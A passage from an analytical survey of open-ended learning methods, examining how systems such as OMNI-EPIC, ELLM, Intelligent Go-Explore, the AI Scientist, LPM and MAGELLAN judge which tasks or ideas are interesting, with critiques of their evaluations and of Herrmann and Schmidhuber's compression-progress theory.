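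### How OMNI-EPIC makes a task

The task archive starts with three descriptions the researchers wrote: cross a bridge with gaps, climb a flight of stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. It then stores every later task the robot attempts, with the task's description, code and a record of whether the robot learned it. Failed tasks are kept because they indicate what is still too hard.

At the start of each round, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, five the robot has learned and five it has failed. It judges similarity by comparing embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code. Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, then reads these examples and proposes a new task in ordinary English. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks instead of different ones so that the model can build on them.

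The instructions to Claude call for a task that is both learnable and interesting. A task counts as interesting if it is novel compared with what the robot has learned, creative or surprising, or "useful according to humans, making it worth learning". To apply the last criterion, Claude has to judge what humans would consider worth doing.

Claude 3 Opus then turns the description into a Python program. The program builds the world, moves any moving parts, calculates the reward and checks whether an attempt is over. If it crashes, the system sends the error message to the model so it can fix the code. After five failed repairs, the system drops the task and requests another.

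A different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. This standard is easy to meet, because GPT-4o may accept a task that satisfies any one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful according to humans, or not too easy for the robot. A dull task would therefore pass if it were difficult.

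If GPT-4o accepts the task, a simulated R2D2 robot trains on it for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The robot can roll forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. Each task gets its own controller, which starts as a copy of the controller for the most similar task the robot has already learned.

Finally, the system checks whether the robot has succeeded, using a separate test that Claude wrote along with the rest of the program. Unlike the reward, which gives partial credit to help the robot learn, the test only returns yes or no. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it. But the test can still be too easy to pass. In one task the robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes, and the code reports success as soon as any domino is falling faster than 0.1 metres per second,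 so toppling a single domino would be enough.

When the robot fails, GPT-4o can revise the task once, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. If the robot fails again, the task goes into the archive as a failure and a new round begins.

### From a bridge with gaps to a bridge that moves

The bridge tasks show how one task leads to another. In the researchers' original version, two platforms 50 metres apart are joined by a bridge 2 metres wide, made of coloured segments with 2-metre gaps between them. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned to cross this bridge and then learned task 1, a bridge whose segments move. The model combined the two in task 4, a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The robot started from its controller for task 1 and learned task 4 too.

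It isn't obvious that task 4 should count as interesting. In the BabyAI experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples in which recombinations of known tasks counted as boring. The bridge arguably deserves different treatment, because jumping a gap while the floor moves is probably harder than handling a gap or a moving floor alone, whereas collecting wood and then stone needs no new skill. Even so, the two systems apply different standards of interest, and the researchers set both by writing the prompts.

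Failures also influence which tasks the model proposes next. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of its later platform tasks. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the model proposed one with the same objective and fewer obstacles. Both changes adapt the difficulty of the tasks to the robot's ability, which is also the purpose of measuring learning progress.

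### A long run without training and five short runs with it

Training the robot is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training and assumed that the robot would learn every task. The tasks soon became different from the three seeds. Only the robot and the ball moved in the seed worlds, but the model invented moving platforms, levers, buttons and moving obstacles. The tasks formed clusters, with kicking a ball in one region, delivering objects in another and crossing difficult terrain in a third.

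Tasks in the same cluster sometimes differed only modestly. Several involve fetching an object. One of these takes place outdoors, another in connected rooms with a five-minute limit, and a third on two levels joined by a ramp with a three-minute limit. Faldor and colleagues call these interesting variations and suggest that practising them could make a robot more adaptable. That is plausible, but this run couldn't test it because no robot practised the tasks.

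One of the more elaborate tasks from the long run shows another weakness of skipping the training. The robot has to clear a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and putting each in the right bin, while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. The published instructions to the model forbid tasks that involve picking things up, because this robot can't do so. But the code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the piece touches its bin, so a robot could pass by pushing the debris around. GPT-4o therefore judged a different task from the one the robot would have learned.

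The researchers then carried out five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the second interest check, done by GPT-4o, rejected only 1 of 23 tasks as uninteresting. The robot learned 16 of the others and failed 6. Either Claude's proposals were already good or GPT-4o's standard was low. The published tasks from this run include two that ask the robot to push a 2-metre, 5-kilogram cube into a target zone with a 3-metre radius, on a floor 50 metres square. These two differ mainly in where the robot starts and what ends an attempt, so they hardly count as separate discoveries. One may be a revision of the other, since the system can rework failed tasks.

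To test whether the tasks build on each other, Faldor and colleagues trained new controllers from scratch on the same tasks. The median success rate was 36.8% (95% interval 31.6–53.7), compared with 63.2% (42.1–69.5) when each controller started from an earlier one. The intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result matters because it distinguishes OMNI-EPIC's tasks from the corridor of coded machines described earlier, where practice on one machine never helps with the next.

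The count of 16 learned tasks depends on the success tests, so Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and say whether it had completed each task. Their answers matched the automatic test 72.7% of the time. The participants judged only success, so their answers are not evidence that the model can tell which tasks are interesting. The researchers report no experiment in which people rated how interesting the tasks were.

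### Removing the archive or the interest judgment

OMNI-EPIC combines several ideas, and the researchers tested two reduced versions to try to separate the effects of each. One had no task archive. The other kept the archive but didn't ask Claude for interesting tasks or use GPT-4o's check.

Faldor and colleagues first compared how varied the tasks were in long runs without training. They turned each task into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the squares that contained at least one task. They reported that the full system filled significantly more squares than either reduced version. But they ran each version only three times, which makes the claim of significance as weak as the one for OMNI's three-run Crafter test. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were in the same direction but not always significant.

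The prompt's definition of interesting lists novelty first, so removing the request for interesting tasks presumably also removed the request for new ones. That would very likely reduce variety. A third version that asked only for novel and learnable tasks would have shown whether the rest of the definition adds anything.

The other comparison measured progress in the runs with training, using a count from earlier research called ANNECS, the Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved. A task counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates it and the system eventually solves it. Since nothing in this rule prevents a system from running up its score with dull tasks, Faldor and colleagues added a condition. A foundation model must also say that the task is interesting compared with those already solved. They call the result ANNECS-OMNI. If $s_i$ is 1 when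 task $i$ meets the original conditions and 0 otherwise, and $J_i$ is 1 when the model finds the task interesting and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{ANNECS} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{ANNECS-OMNI} = \sum_i s_i J_i.$$

OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs, and its score was still rising when the runs ended. The researchers call this a new high point in the search for open-ended algorithms.

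The measure is circular. OMNI-EPIC trains only on tasks that a foundation model has found interesting, and ANNECS-OMNI then uses a foundation model to judge whether those tasks are interesting. In the published results the two counts are identical for OMNI-EPIC, so $J_i$ was 1 for every task the robot learned. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that all the learned tasks are interesting, but two similar judges that shared the same mistakes would also produce identical counts. If both rated each new machine in the corridor as interesting, ANNECS-OMNI would rise forever there too.

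OMNI-EPIC also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't depend on any judgment of interest, so the circularity doesn't undermine the whole result. Asking for interesting tasks seems to have increased the number of suitable tasks that the robot solved. This may be partly because GPT-4o's criteria include that a task not be too easy, which overlaps with the first condition of ANNECS.

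The researchers also tried three smaller changes. Compared with 16 tasks for the full system, the robot learned 5 when the system chose its examples from the archive uniformly instead of by similarity, 7 when Claude was shown no failed tasks, and none when the prompt asked for interesting tasks without asking for learnable ones. Each result appears to come from a single run. The last change suggests that choosing interesting tasks doesn't help a learner without some control over difficulty. However, the revised prompt also told Claude to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains, which the normal prompt does not, and that instruction may have caused some of the failure.

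### Suggesting goals during play

A language model can also steer a learner from moment to moment. Du, Watkins and colleagues tried this a few months before OMNI appeared, with a method called ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), described in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023).

At each step, one program describes the learner's surroundings in words and a language model suggests goals. Another program describes what the learner then does. If $c$ is that description, $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the suggested goals and $\Delta$ is the similarity between the embeddings of two phrases, the reward is

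$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode, so that it can't keep repeating an easy one. Du and colleagues found this rule essential.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft that OMNI also used. The original game has a single "do" action, which eats a plant or attacks a zombie depending on what is in front of the player. They replaced it with specific combinations of verbs and nouns, which let the learner also attempt actions such as eating a zombie. As in OMNI, the researchers added the distractions that the language model was supposed to filter out. They asked Codex, an OpenAI model, "What do you do?", a prompt better suited to getting a sensible next move than an interesting one.

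ELLM's learner unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, while every method that sought only novelty stayed below 3. One of those methods rewarded any new goal that the game could express, even senseless ones. An oracle version rewarded only sensible goals and unlocked 9. Both used exact rewards from the game and the same rule against repetition, so the difference between them comes from knowing which goals make sense. The language model supplied roughly half of that benefit.

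It did so despite many mistakes. Of the goals it suggested, 64.9% were sensible and achievable. Another 16.4% went against common sense, yet these accounted for 32.4% of the rewards, about twice their share of the suggestions. The omissions may matter more. The model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such a gap can permanently prevent a learner from acquiring a key skill. A novelty reward would still reinforce making the pickaxe if the learner did it by chance, so they propose combining the two kinds of reward.

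In a second experiment, a simulated robot tidied rooms. People had previously said where each object belonged, and a language model had to guess those places. Its accuracy on correct placements was 85.7% and 87.5% in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 66.7% in the others. ELLM's advantage during training was also much larger in the first two rooms. Four rooms are weak evidence, but they suggest that the method works to the extent that the model can predict what people would do. Some of the model's supposed errors were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

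### Choosing which discoveries to return to

Go-Explore is a family of methods that save promising situations, return to them and explore from there. This prevents a learner from forgetting how to reach a remote place it once found. The original versions outperformed people in several difficult Atari games, but they relied on hand-written rules for deciding what to save and where to return. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the rules depended on whether the player had reached a new location or was carrying more keys.

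*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced these rules with GPT-4. The model picks a saved state to return to, chooses a few actions from there, and decides whether each state it reaches is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. The prompt defines such a state as one that is novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone to something else. Because GPT-4 already has a goal, it only has to recognise what might help, rather than decide what is worth doing in general.

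Lu, Hu and Clune removed the model from one role at a time and measured how often the system still solved the problem in each of three tests. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the BabyAI task, the player puts one object next to another. In the Cooking Game, the player explores a house described in text, finds a recipe and prepares the meal.

| Share of problems solved | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
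|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in all three roles | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of state to return to | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every state saved in the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three changes together | 61% | 4% | 0% |

The fourth row gives the clearest comparison of a system with and without the interest judgment. The game determines whether the player has won, so the score doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Without GPT-4's filter on the archive, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points in BabyAI and 28 in the Cooking Game.

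These two tests had only 25 runs for each version. In the Cooking Game, the numbers correspond to 23 successes with the filter and 16 without it. If the runs are independent, Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04. In BabyAI, the counts are 21 and 16, and the p-value is about 0.2. The filter probably helps, but the evidence is moderate for the Cooking Game and weak for BabyAI.

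Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting caused it. Without the filter, the archive grew from about 26 states to about 204 in BabyAI, and from about 4 to about 22 in the Cooking Game. GPT-4 then had to choose which state to return to from a list five to eight times as long, many of whose entries were presumably near-duplicates. Lu, Hu and Clune point out that filtering keeps the text GPT-4 has to read short. The comparisons didn't include a simple program that deleted near-duplicates or one that kept a random sample of the same size as the filtered archive, and either might have recovered much of the loss.

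Performance dropped most when random actions replaced the model's, but choosing actions has little to do with judging what is interesting. Random actions also explain most of the gap between the new method and classic Go-Explore, which solved 4% of the BabyAI problems and none in the Cooking Game. Classic Go-Explore chooses actions at random and normally takes millions of steps, but in BabyAI it had 250.

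### Rating research ideas

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide which research ideas to pursue. Poor judgments of interest are harder to detect in this task than in the systems described so far, where they eventually become apparent when a robot learns little or a game ends in failure.

The system starts with a small working experiment in machine learning, such as a program that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A language model considers an archive of earlier ideas, proposes a research direction, and scores its proposal for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the scientific literature and discards ideas too close to existing work. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes a paper, for less than $15. An automated reviewer grades the paper, and the system can use the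 grades when generating the next round of ideas.

Lu, Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2022. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 0.65. They give a figure of 0.66 for human reviewers, but from a different conference. The automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers, and rejected 39% of those it should have accepted, compared with 52%.

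These results are for the best version, which used GPT-4o with an adjusted threshold for acceptance. Without an adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o mini rejected 94% of the papers that the conference had accepted. After adjustment, both reached a balanced accuracy of 0.59. The raw verdicts therefore depended heavily on each model's overall tendency to accept or reject papers, and someone had to choose a sensible threshold for each model.

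This test also concerns finished papers, whereas the interestingness score applies to an idea before anyone has done the work. The model has to predict whether its own proposal will lead to results worth having, without any results to look at. A direct test would replace the interestingness scores with random numbers, run the rest of the system unchanged, and ask researchers to rate papers from both versions without knowing which version produced them.

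The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) lists a second generation of the AI Scientist and DeepScientist among later attempts to automate the whole cycle from idea to experiment. Later evaluations often don't score interest separately. For example, *EvoScientist* (2026) compares ideas by prompting a model to rate their clarity, novelty, feasibility and relevance. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a definition of novelty that includes introducing "new, unseen, and interesting ideas", so a high novelty score could mean either that an idea is new or that it is interesting.

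*SciDER* (2026) measures novelty without asking for an opinion, using a benchmark that calculates how far an idea lies from the existing literature, weighted by the impact of the papers concerned. Its best version scores higher on this benchmark than the second AI Scientist. The approach closely resembles novelty search with the published literature as the archive. Human judgment still enters through the citations, which record what other researchers found worth building on.

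Neither approach is yet very accurate. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a test of one method that compares ideas with the literature. The method's rank correlation with expert ratings of 93 ideas was 0.384, where 1 would mean the same ordering as the experts and 0 no relationship. The small model GPT-5 Mini scored 0.385, so the comparison with the literature gave no visible advantage. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes an earlier study with over 100 language-processing researchers, in which models' judgments of novelty agreed with expert reviewers less than other people's did.

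Models also tend to overrate ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites two recent evaluations that found a pervasive optimism bias, which makes models unreliable as a first filter for ideas. A judge that overrates all ideas equally can still pick the best of several. But if it has to decide whether a single idea is good enough, as GPT-4o does in OMNI-EPIC's second check, it lets almost everything through.

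## The case for measuring interest without human judgment

One reason to look for a measure of interest that doesn't depend on opinion is that a judge can overrate ideas. Some researchers think novelty seeking went wrong because the early rewards measured the wrong thing, and that a better measure of the learner's own progress would fix it without relying on judgments from people, or from a model trained on their writing, about what is worth doing. Their evidence is strongest for the problem of random noise.

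### Subtracting the noise

Prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of experience and shrinks with practice. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and stays however much the learner practises. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, proposed estimating the aleatoric part and subtracting it from the reward. For each of the $D$ numbers in the next observation, such as the brightness of a pixel, their network predicts a value $\hat{s}_j$ and also a variance $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$, which is how widely it expects the true value $s_j$ to scatter. The reward is

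$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\right],$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract.

If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every frame. The variance is also 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is zero and the learner has no incentive to keep watching. The network could in principle attribute all its prediction errors to noise, so the training penalises large variance estimates.

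Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected reward became equal for both. They also put a television that the learner could control into simulated worlds of four and six rooms. Corrected and uncorrected learners explored about equally well without the television, but only the corrected learners explored much of the rooms when it was present.

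### Rewarding improvement directly

The correction takes time to work, because the network must learn how noisy something is before it can discount it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid the estimate of noise and reward learning progress, as Schmidhuber had suggested in 1991. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other learns from a queue of recent mistakes how wrong the previous version of that predictor would usually be in a given situation. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current version's mean squared error and $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the expected logarithm for the previous version, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, the reward is

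$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t.$$

Because the formula uses logarithms, halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 8 to 4 or from 0.08 to 0.04. On a random screen, the new version does no better than the old one, so the reward averages zero, although it can be above or below zero on single frames.

Hou and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. A small reward therefore guarantees that the model learned little. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the bound allows a large reward even when the model learned little.

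In the digit test, LPM's reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. The 2021 method took about 400 steps and gave different rewards for the two kinds until then. A harder test used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, which the learner saw as colour images. In one version, a wall showed new random pixels at every step. In another, standing idle replaced the learner's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states visited slightly more places than LPM, 1,276 compared with about 1,269 implied by LPM's published average. Oddly, LPM explored more with the noisy wall than without it, most likely because of variation between the ten runs.

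The drawback of resisting noise is clearer in MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each learner visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers instead of its true position and speed.

| Share of cells visited, mean of five runs | Without noise | With noise |
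|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on what the learner can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least coverage, but three of the other methods in the table explored more when there was no noise. Its 6-point lead over the second-placed method in the noisy version is also uncertain, since its standard deviation there was 14.6 points. The method in the last row, which Burda and colleagues had also tested with a television, lost 86% of its coverage.

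In three Atari games, Hou and colleagues again showed the agent random photographs when it idled. LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored best in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added. LPM also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took about 50 million.

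These results are good evidence that a learner can deal with random noise without being told which observations people care about. However, all the distractions in these tests were pure noise, and none offered an endless supply of easy things to learn.

### Predicting progress on untried goals

OMNI measured progress by regularly testing its learner on every task, which is manageable with a thousand tasks but impractical with millions. Updating the estimate for a task only when the learner practises it takes little compute, but it misses any improvement that comes from practising other tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the learner's success on any goal, including goals it has never tried.

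The learner is a small language model that reads a description of a scene and chooses one of eight actions. A second copy of the same model, with a few extra layers, reads each goal and estimates the probability that the learner will succeed. After practice, the system corrects the estimates using recent successes and failures. It also keeps older versions of the estimator. If $C_t(g)$ is the current estimate for goal $g$ and $C_{t-N}(g)$ the estimate from $N$ updates earlier, the progress on that goal is

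$$|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|.$$

Suppose the learner has been practising growing one animal, and its estimated chance of growing a similar one has risen from 20% to 60%. The similar goal then gets a progress score of 0.4 before the learner has attempted it. A goal whose estimated chance of success has always been about zero gets a score near zero. The system chooses some goals at random and samples the rest in proportion to these scores. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

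Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world in which the learner picks up objects and grows plants, herbivores and carnivores. Growing a lion takes a chain of steps that begins with water, so the goal is impossible in a scene without water. The researchers used 25,000 of the world's roughly 20 million combinations of goal and scene. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking things up and 0.1%, or 25 goals, involved growing carnivores. Uniform sampling would give those 25 goals only about 500 of the 500,000 practice episodes.

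MAGELLAN was the only method without expert knowledge to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. It needed no extra test episodes to measure progress. On goals held back from training, its estimate of success was off by 0.11 on average, and by 0.30 for carnivores. A method that tracked each goal separately, and so assumed zero success on anything new, was off by 0.53 on average.

A method that received the categories from the researchers, including a separate group for all the impossible goals, still learned faster than MAGELLAN. It could try one group after another and quickly drop the impossible one, while MAGELLAN had to explore goal by goal. MAGELLAN also needed existing progress to generalise from. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the learner was improving on carnivores, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and matched the other method. When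 they replaced the goals while the learner was making no progress, MAGELLAN took longer than the other method to find something it could learn.

The estimator starts from a language model, so it still depends on human-made data. But the text alone wasn't enough. The estimator performed poorly when the researchers froze the language model and trained only the extra layers. Its internal map of the goals had no visible structure before training, but afterward the impossible goals were separate from the rest. The useful grouping therefore depended on what this learner had managed to do.

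This approach could also remove some trivial variations. If learning to collect two pieces of wood also teaches the learner to collect three, the estimates for both tasks rise together. Once both are high and stable, neither task shows further progress, and no one has to judge the second task uninteresting. Gaven and colleagues didn't test this with deliberate near-duplicates. They also advise against applying their findings to real-world open-ended learning, because they used small models in a controlled world.

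### Interest as a forecast

MAGELLAN uses past progress as a stand-in for future progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when that is justified. Schmidhuber's original version of compression progress measures what a learner has already gained, but a system choosing what to study next needs an estimate beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a forecast of compression progress. This fits everyday usage, since people often call a thing interesting because they suspect there is more to find out about it.

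Their theory rests on the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. The time-bounded version, $K^r(x)$, counts only programs that finish within $r$ steps. When $r$ is small, the shortest program may have to contain the whole string. A larger $r$ can allow shorter programs that take longer to calculate the string. As $r$ grows, $K^r(x)$ therefore never rises. It may stay level for a long time and then drop, and each drop is a breakthrough that more computation makes available.

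Herrmann and Schmidhuber join a new object $o$ to $B$, the learner's compressed record of its past, and look at the curve for the two together. Random noise adds bits that nothing can shorten. An object with a pattern of its own allows some immediate saving. The most interesting objects reveal a shorter description of things already in the record, or become much easier to describe because of them.

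They then ask how likely another drop is, given the curve so far. Any description has a part that captures structure and a part that lists the remaining patternless detail. Let $\hat{m}$ be the size in bits of the structural part at the last drop, let $t$ be the largest structural part considered so far, and let $\hat{n}$ be the length of the string. The probability of another drop is

$$2^{-(t-\hat{m}) + O(\log \hat{n})}.$$

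The gap $t - \hat{m}$ is called the stagnation length. Every extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance of another breakthrough, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The term $O(\log \hat{n})$ is an error of unknown size that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For a million-bit string, that logarithm is about 20, so the formula can't distinguish a stagnation of 5 bits from one of 10.

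The result comes from counting strings. Suppose the best description so far has 100 bits, and the last drop came when 20 of them described structure. The other 80 bits are arbitrary detail, so about $2^{80}$ strings fit this pattern if no further drop comes. If another drop comes when 50 bits describe structure, and it shortens the total to 99 bits, only 49 bits of detail can vary, so there are about $2^{49}$ such strings. Strings with no further drop therefore outnumber these by about two billion to one. Late drops are rare because more bits of structure leave fewer bits of detail to vary.

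### Which strings a learner should expect

Turning a count of strings into a probability requires an assumption about how likely the learner is to meet each string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three such assumptions, or priors. The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, as if each had been typed at random. The algorithmic prior treats strings as the output of randomly typed programs, so strings with short programs are much more likely. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

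Under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, the chance of a further drop shrinks exponentially with stagnation, but the expected saving is very different. If the best description in the example is 100 bits long and the search has reached structural sizes of 50 bits, the expected final length after another drop is about 98 bits under the length prior, because strings that can be shortened a lot are so rare that almost all improvements are tiny. The algorithmic prior makes each of those compressible strings more likely by exactly enough to cancel its rarity, so after another drop all final lengths between 50 and 100 bits are about equally likely, and the expected length is 75 bits.

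In this example, a drop is also about 49 times as likely under the algorithmic prior. Together, the two differences make the expected progress about 610 times as large. How optimistic a learner should be about a stalled problem therefore depends heavily on whether its world consists of arbitrary strings or of the products of short programs. The theory doesn't determine which, although the success of simple laws in physics makes the algorithmic prior attractive. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is practically zero, on the reasoning that the learner would already have found any quick way to compress the string.

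In this theory, the time since the last drop matters, while the number and size of the drops make almost no difference, as long as they weren't tiny. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with methods such as MAGELLAN, which favour goals with large recent progress. They suggest tracking how recently each task produced substantial progress.

The theory measures stagnation length in bits of structure, so describing it as time since the last breakthrough is slightly misleading. It converts bits into running time using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. That function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so many of the running times are physically impossible.

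### Tests on tag systems, Rule 110 and Brainfuck

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments with realistic running times. They chose three simple systems, each of which can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory. A 2-tag system repeatedly reads the first letter of a word, deletes the first two letters and appends the string assigned to the letter it read. Rule 110 updates each cell in a row of black and white cells according to its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character commands, of which they used seven.

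They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps each, which gave about 120 million tag systems, 34 million starting rows for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion Brainfuck programs. When several programs produced the same output, they could see how the shortest available program changed as they allowed more time. They then calculated how much more compression followed, on average, after stagnation of different lengths.

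In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less compression was still to come. The algorithmic prior again gave higher expectations than the length prior. The speed prior gave higher expectations than the theory had predicted, especially for Rule 110, where even short programs need a long time to produce anything complicated.

Agreement between three such different systems suggests that the pattern isn't an accident of one programming language. Part of the pattern was inevitable, because every run stopped at 100,000 steps and the remaining progress had to reach zero by then. The useful result is how early it fell. The outputs also came from very short programs, at most 11 characters long in Brainfuck, so the experiments support the claim that recent progress predicts further progress only for simple computations. No learner used the forecasts to choose what to study,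 so the experiments don't show whether a learner that follows the rule discovers more than one that doesn't.

### Their objections to OMNI

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that asking a language model works in practice, but doubt how far it will generalise. They say OMNI in effect chooses tasks by what a human would want to learn next. People and artificial learners have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so what teaches a person may not teach a machine. OMNI's synonym experiment is an example, because GPT-3 classed tasks as uninteresting when the learner still had to practise them.

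A supporter of OMNI might reply that a better prompt corrected the mistake in that example. OMNI also measures learning progress directly, so it doesn't rely on the model alone to determine what the learner can learn. The objection is more serious when nobody understands the learner well enough to describe it in a prompt.

Another objection is that a language model can't inspect itself to find out whether more work on a problem would improve it. It can only read a description of the problem and judge it as an outsider would. MAGELLAN partly addresses this by training a language model on its own successes and failures. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that doing this on a larger scale would be hard because the right answer changes as the system learns, each correct label may require a whole training run, and it is difficult to tell which examples in a large batch caused an improvement.

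They also doubt that a language model could tell a promising direction from a dead end in a field that people haven't explored. This is plausible, since the model would have little human writing to draw on. But their own rule needs some recent progress before it can recommend anything, so it would also help little with the first step into such a field.

These objections reflect a disagreement about the goal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think true open-endedness has to be fully autonomous, without people filtering what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues want the system to produce things of value to people, and someone who shares that goal will care less that a model judge depends on human taste.

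### Trivial variations still count as progress

None of these measures gives a learner a reason to leave the corridor of coded machines, and the recency rule may make the problem worse. The learner's last breakthrough is never more than one machine old, even at the thousandth machine, so the corridor always looks promising. A difficult scientific question that has stumped the learner for a year looks hopeless by comparison.

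Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer the related complaint that their theory ignores content by saying that knowledge of content amounts to a choice of prior. An inexperienced learner can rely only on the shape of the curve, but a more mature one could learn that some families of objects, such as mathematical proofs, tend to keep rewarding study. They also suspect that natural systems such as weather and living things contain regularities at many levels, so each discovery raises new puzzles. For these systems, a long history of progress should be a better guide than the latest drop in the curve. They leave open how to define a prior that favours such objects.

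Knowing the family wouldn't get a learner out of the corridor, however, because studying the corridor does keep producing rewards. A more promising remedy is to reward an object only for the savings it brings to the rest of the record. An arbitrary code that applies to one machine would then get no reward, while a law of nature would get a large one. This kind of saving is what Herrmann and Schmidhuber mean by interesting in context, but their formula adds it to all the others.

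*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) proposes a different internal standard. It describes a learner by its basic operations, or primitives, and its rules for combining them. Together these determine everything the learner could construct. Something counts as interesting if it enlarges that range, by adding either a primitive that makes new combinations possible or a new way of combining existing primitives.

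This deals well with most of OMNI's distractors. A learner that can collect wood, collect stone and do one thing after another can already construct "collect wood and stone" and "collect wood ten times", so neither is interesting. Making a pickaxe might be, because it makes other tasks possible. Momennejad and Raileanu also want the set of primitives to be small and reusable in very different environments, which should exclude a code that works on only one machine. But that depends on which environments count. In a world made up mostly of coded machines, a trick for decoding them faster would be extremely reusable. The framework is still a proposal, which they illustrate with cases from physics, evolution and neuroscience.

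### The encrypted stream

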